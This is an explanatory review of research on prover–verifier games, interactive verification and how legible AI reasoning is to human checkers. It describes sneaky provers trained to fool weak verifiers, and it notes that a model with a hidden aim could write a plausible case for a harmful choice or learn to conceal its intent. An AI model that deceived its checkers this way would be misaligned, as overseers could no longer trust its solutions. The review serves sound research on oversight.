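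Suppose verifier A has a 90% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. Verifier B has a 99% chance on 990 of them and a 10% chance on the other ten, which include questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no". B has the lower average loss, about 0.03 against 0.11 using natural logarithms. But B's worst error rate is 90% for each answer, and the two rates add up to 1.8, while A's add up to 0.2. Only A is valid, and a prover who could choose the question would make B answer wrongly 90% of the time.

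Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average error rate with the worst-case rate and let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. Let W₁ be the verifier's worst-case error rate on "yes" questions and W₀ its worst-case error rate on "no" questions. The verifier minimises W₁ + W₀, and the prover minimises W₁ − W₀. When the verifier commits to its strategy first, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. In theory, this protocol can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle, with only one prover.

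They also propose a version with two provers who share a goal but can't communicate during questioning. The verifier can cross-examine them and look for contradictions. This lets it check problems in a still larger class, NEXP, where a written proof may be exponentially long.

The worst case is hard to train on because nobody can try every question. One remedy in the paper is a third player that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst. The experiments used neither this third player nor the paper's more elaborate methods for finding a leader's best strategy.

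In one experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points, were the same apart from the labelling of the points. The verifier could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. Verifiers using this question-and-answer protocol learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while those using the single-message protocol, debate or two cooperating provers did not improve. The benefit was largest for verifiers that couldn't solve the task alone but were large enough to learn how to question a prover. The task favours the question-and-answer protocol, because asking about one point at a time is a simple strategy for a verifier with one prover to learn.

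The other experiment is closer to practical use. Hammond and Adam-Day took human-written Python solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o-mini also served as the verifier, with GPT-4o as the prover. They fine-tuned both for eight rounds on the conversations that had earned them a positive reward. Every protocol gave better accuracy than a verifier trained alone. Accuracy rose most, by around 11%, when the verifier questioned one prover or two cooperating provers.

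Debate gained less because its verifier rejected too many programs. A prover arguing for rejection only has to point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. The training method made this worse by keeping only conversations that ended in a correct verdict. A verifier that rejects nearly everything is correct mostly on faulty programs, so the verifier learned mainly from rejections.

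To correct this, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in a share of the training conversations that fell from 80% to zero. Average accuracy changed little for the interactive protocols but rose considerably for the verifier working alone. Some of the 11% advantage therefore probably came from a badly trained baseline.

The evidence about repeated failures is less affected by this problem. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test question ten times and counted the questions on which the verifier was wrong every time, which are dangerous because a majority vote over several conversations can't correct them. Most of the interactive protocols had clearly fewer such questions than the verifier working alone, and two cooperating provers had the fewest. Under both training methods, the lone verifier was either always right or always wrong on many questions, while verifiers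 that could talk to a prover mostly were not. But in those runs each verifier faced the provers it had trained with, so the count doesn't measure how it would do against a new attacker trained to exploit it.

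## Whether machine-checkable solutions are easier for people, and what they cost in accuracy

A verifier that is hard to fool can filter out wrong solutions by itself, but Kirchner and colleagues ultimately wanted solutions that people can check. Their prover trains only against a small model, so its value for human oversight depends on the assumption that people can reliably judge whatever that model can. Using a small model instead of people lets researchers score far more solutions than people could read and choose how much weaker than the prover the model should be. The substitution could fail if different things are difficult for people and small models.

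### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested the assumption by collecting 15,983 judgements of solutions to grade-school problems from 75 contractors. Each contractor had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, with no calculator or scratch paper, and never learned whether the verdict was right. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions from each model and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

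Their sample task is to find the total weight of a container holding a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird. The solution works out each animal's weight in a few lines, includes a passing statement that the pink frog "is a green toad", and then adds the weights in one long chain of nested sums. The answer, 260 pounds, is correct. People have 45 seconds to read all this, so the task partly tests reading speed.

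When training rewarded only correct answers, the model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Later they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Contractors took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a developer most needs a check.

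With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved fewer problems. The game therefore preserved legibility while the prover's accuracy rose, but it didn't make solutions easier to check than before training.

The incorrect solutions in this study were honest mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues showed people the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell in later rounds. The researchers warn that the pilot may be flawed because contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and could have learned or tired. Fatigue could explain the fall, whereas learning would have made it look smaller.

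If the fall is real, it supports the assumption, since the same errors became harder for both the small verifier and people to catch. But it is also a problem for human checkers, who read the finished solutions without the training the verifier gets on tricks from earlier rounds.

Another result from the same pilot counts against the assumption. Training provers on the verifier's score alone made later verifiers harder to fool, but contractors became no better at judging the provers' solutions.

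### The size and causes of the legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy lost by training for checkability as well as correctness. Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, so the helpful prover gives twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

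One likely cause of the lower accuracy is that the prover works out the answer in the same text it shows to the verifier, so pressure to write clearly also limits how it can reason. False starts and second attempts may help a model find the answer, but they make the solution harder to follow.

Sharing weights between the helpful and sneaky provers may also reduce accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was learning to give wrong answers. The signed reward also penalises correct solutions that the verifier scores as unconvincing.

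Part of the gap depends on when Kirchner and colleagues stopped training. An earlier version of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but more legible, and they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The helpful prover was also still improving in later rounds. The researchers did not run experiments to separate these causes, so the 20-point loss of accuracy applies to this training method and not to legibility training in general.

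### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve problems and another to make the solutions legible. Kim and Lee did this with a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only to get correct answers, then froze it and trained the translator to rewrite the solver's working. A sneaky translator produces a rewrite that supports a wrong answer.

Let s be the solver's solution to problem x, and τ(s) the translation. As before, c is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and v is the verifier's score. Kim and Lee want three conditions to hold for every problem:

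- Faithfulness: τ(s) gives the same final answer as s.
- Completeness: if c(x, τ(s)) = 1, then v(x, τ(s)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every possible solution z′, if c(x, z′) = 0, then v(x, z′) = 0.

Completeness therefore no longer requires solving every problem, but soundness is stricter than in the original game because it must hold for any text.

They prove that a translator and verifier meet all three conditions if and only if they form an equilibrium with some sneaky translator when the verifier moves first. The proof resembles the one for the original game, but it must also cover problems the solver gets wrong. On those, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, so it is in effect a second sneaky translator. A sound verifier gives both a score of zero.

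The models in the experiment, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 1.5B, were small and fairly old, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy seems to have vanished, but this follows almost automatically from the design. The prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator followed on 99.8% of the test problems. A translator that wrote only the answer would have scored just as well on accuracy. Any loss from making solutions legible would now show up as correct answers with proofs that a checker can't follow. Kim and Lee do not report how many such cases there were, and they ran no human study.

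The researchers' version of the original game was 35 points less accurate than the solver, compared with 20 points in the original experiment. They had changed the models, the training algorithm and the reward, and had given the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They also suggest that the prover did badly because it could not reason before writing its proof. If so, letting an ordinary prover think privately first might recover much of the loss without a separate translator.

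One of the sample problems casts doubt on the translations themselves. It asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states yesterday's figure as 42, calculates 126 for today, and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator takes the same two steps but answers 126. The solutions differ mathematically only in the last line, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which is correct.

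Before training, the faithful translation of this problem was long-winded but included the addition. Training made the translation shorter and, in this case, harder to check. A single sample can't show how often this happened, but missing steps are a serious weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions in written reasoning were harder for both people and models to detect than contradictions or invented facts.

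### A valid proof and the reasoning behind the answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. In most other research, an explanation is faithful only if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. A translated proof can meet Kim and Lee's definition without doing that. For example, the solver might have guessed the answer from a pattern, and the translator might then have found a sound argument for it.

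Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as being able to verify a solution regardless of how the prover reasoned, and they argue that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding the model. This position is reasonable for mathematics, where a valid proof is valid however it was produced, but less so for research plans or advice, because a model with a hidden aim could choose a harmful option and then write a plausible case for it.

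Kirchner and colleagues note that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach the model to conceal its intent. An advantage of using a separate translator is that this training pressure applies to the rewritten proof, while the solver's original working remains available for inspection.

The original working may not be a reliable record either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models' written steps on grade-school mathematics could be invalid even when the final answer was right. Both prover–verifier games decide correctness by the final answer, so they would label such a solution correct and train the verifier to accept it.

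Faithfulness and legibility can also improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model to rely on its stated reasoning raised its legibility score by 1.5 points, while training for correctness alone lowered it by 2.1. Both changes are small, and a language model assigned the scores, so the result assumes that a model can stand in for a human reader.

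### What people and models find difficult

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption more directly in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, some with the model's justification and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. For three language models that had to reply immediately, the justification raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

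Much of the large apparent difference between people and models comes from how the researchers chose the 40 items. For half of them, they deliberately picked cases that a model had misjudged from the answer alone, which pushed the models' starting accuracy towards 50%. When the models could reason briefly first, they scored 85.0% without the justification, close to the students' score. The students' decline was only four judgements out of 152, so it is no evidence that justifications make people less accurate.

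The study suggests that readers who can solve a problem themselves gain little from a written solution. It also found that the students and the models agreed moderately on individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 when both saw the justification (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhu and colleagues then used model raters to compare justifications from seven models. Errors from models that were more accurate overall tended to be harder to spot. Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps or simpler language did not reliably help, and on grade-school problems it made errors and correct answers harder to tell apart. In mathematics, comparing a solution with the model's other attempts and pointing out where they disagreed improved the raters' balanced accuracy by about two to eight points. A translator that only tidies up a solution may therefore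 make it more pleasant to read without exposing its mistakes.

Presentation can still matter to people. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to grade-school problems. Verification accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps, and people using the diagram were about seven seconds faster per question. A prover trained against a model that reads only text could not learn that a diagram helps. Nine tenths of the solutions in the pool contained planted errors, so the study provides little evidence about whether people wrongly reject good solutions.

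People and models may differ most in how the length of reasoning affects them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could reach the correct answer. Longer reasoning tended to help the weak models more (correlation 0.68). But in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people complained that long reasoning overloaded them and that they could not trace the premises to the conclusions.

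The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 produced the third most helpful reasoning for weak models among the 12 that Roytburg and colleagues tested. But when Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning text, R1's raw reasoning came last. It scored 3.46 out of 5 for how understandable it was, compared with 4.55 for summaries of the same reasoning. These ratings come from a different task, and a reader can find an explanation clear and still miss its mistake, but they are a reason to doubt that text that helps a small model will also suit a person.

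Roytburg and colleagues' results are also relevant to the legibility tax, although their study had no human readers. More accurate models tended to be less helpful to weak models, and the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can do well on both.

### A test with expert readers

These studies used problems that many students could solve, while AI systems now prove results that challenge professional mathematicians. At that level, a proof assistant such as Lean can replace the small verifier and check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For ten proofs released by OpenAI, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calculated that a person would have to read only 0.263% of the code to do this. But the reader also has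 to compare 218 specially defined terms with their standard meanings, which takes an expert.

A machine-checked proof may still be hard to learn from. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports Terence Tao's observation that agents tend to write much longer proofs than people would and rarely find a way to reorganise them to make them readable. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that AI-written mathematics often lacks the overview a reader needs to decide whether an argument is worth the time.

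An experiment on legibility at this level would need arguments that experts could not reconstruct in the time allowed. Experts would read them in random order, in versions from models trained for correctness or for checkability, or in versions translated afterwards. Some experts would see only the claim. The wrong arguments should include honest mistakes and attempts to deceive. Experts should have to locate the flaw, since they could reject a wrong argument for a mistaken reason. A small verifier would score the same texts, to show whether it and the experts misjudge the same ones.

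*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) reports that an AI system's original proof was completely valid and that mathematicians then improved it significantly. Researchers could plant the same error in both versions and compare how often experts catch it. Machine checking can't supply all the correctness labels, because an informal proof of a true theorem may still have a gap.

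The main obstacle is expert time. Reliably detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 90% takes about 200 independent judgements of each version. If each judgement took an hour, comparing two versions would take 400 hours. Experts are already in short supply. *Mathematics in the age of AI* reports that many AI-generated proofs submitted to collections of open problems are still waiting for someone qualified to vouch for them.
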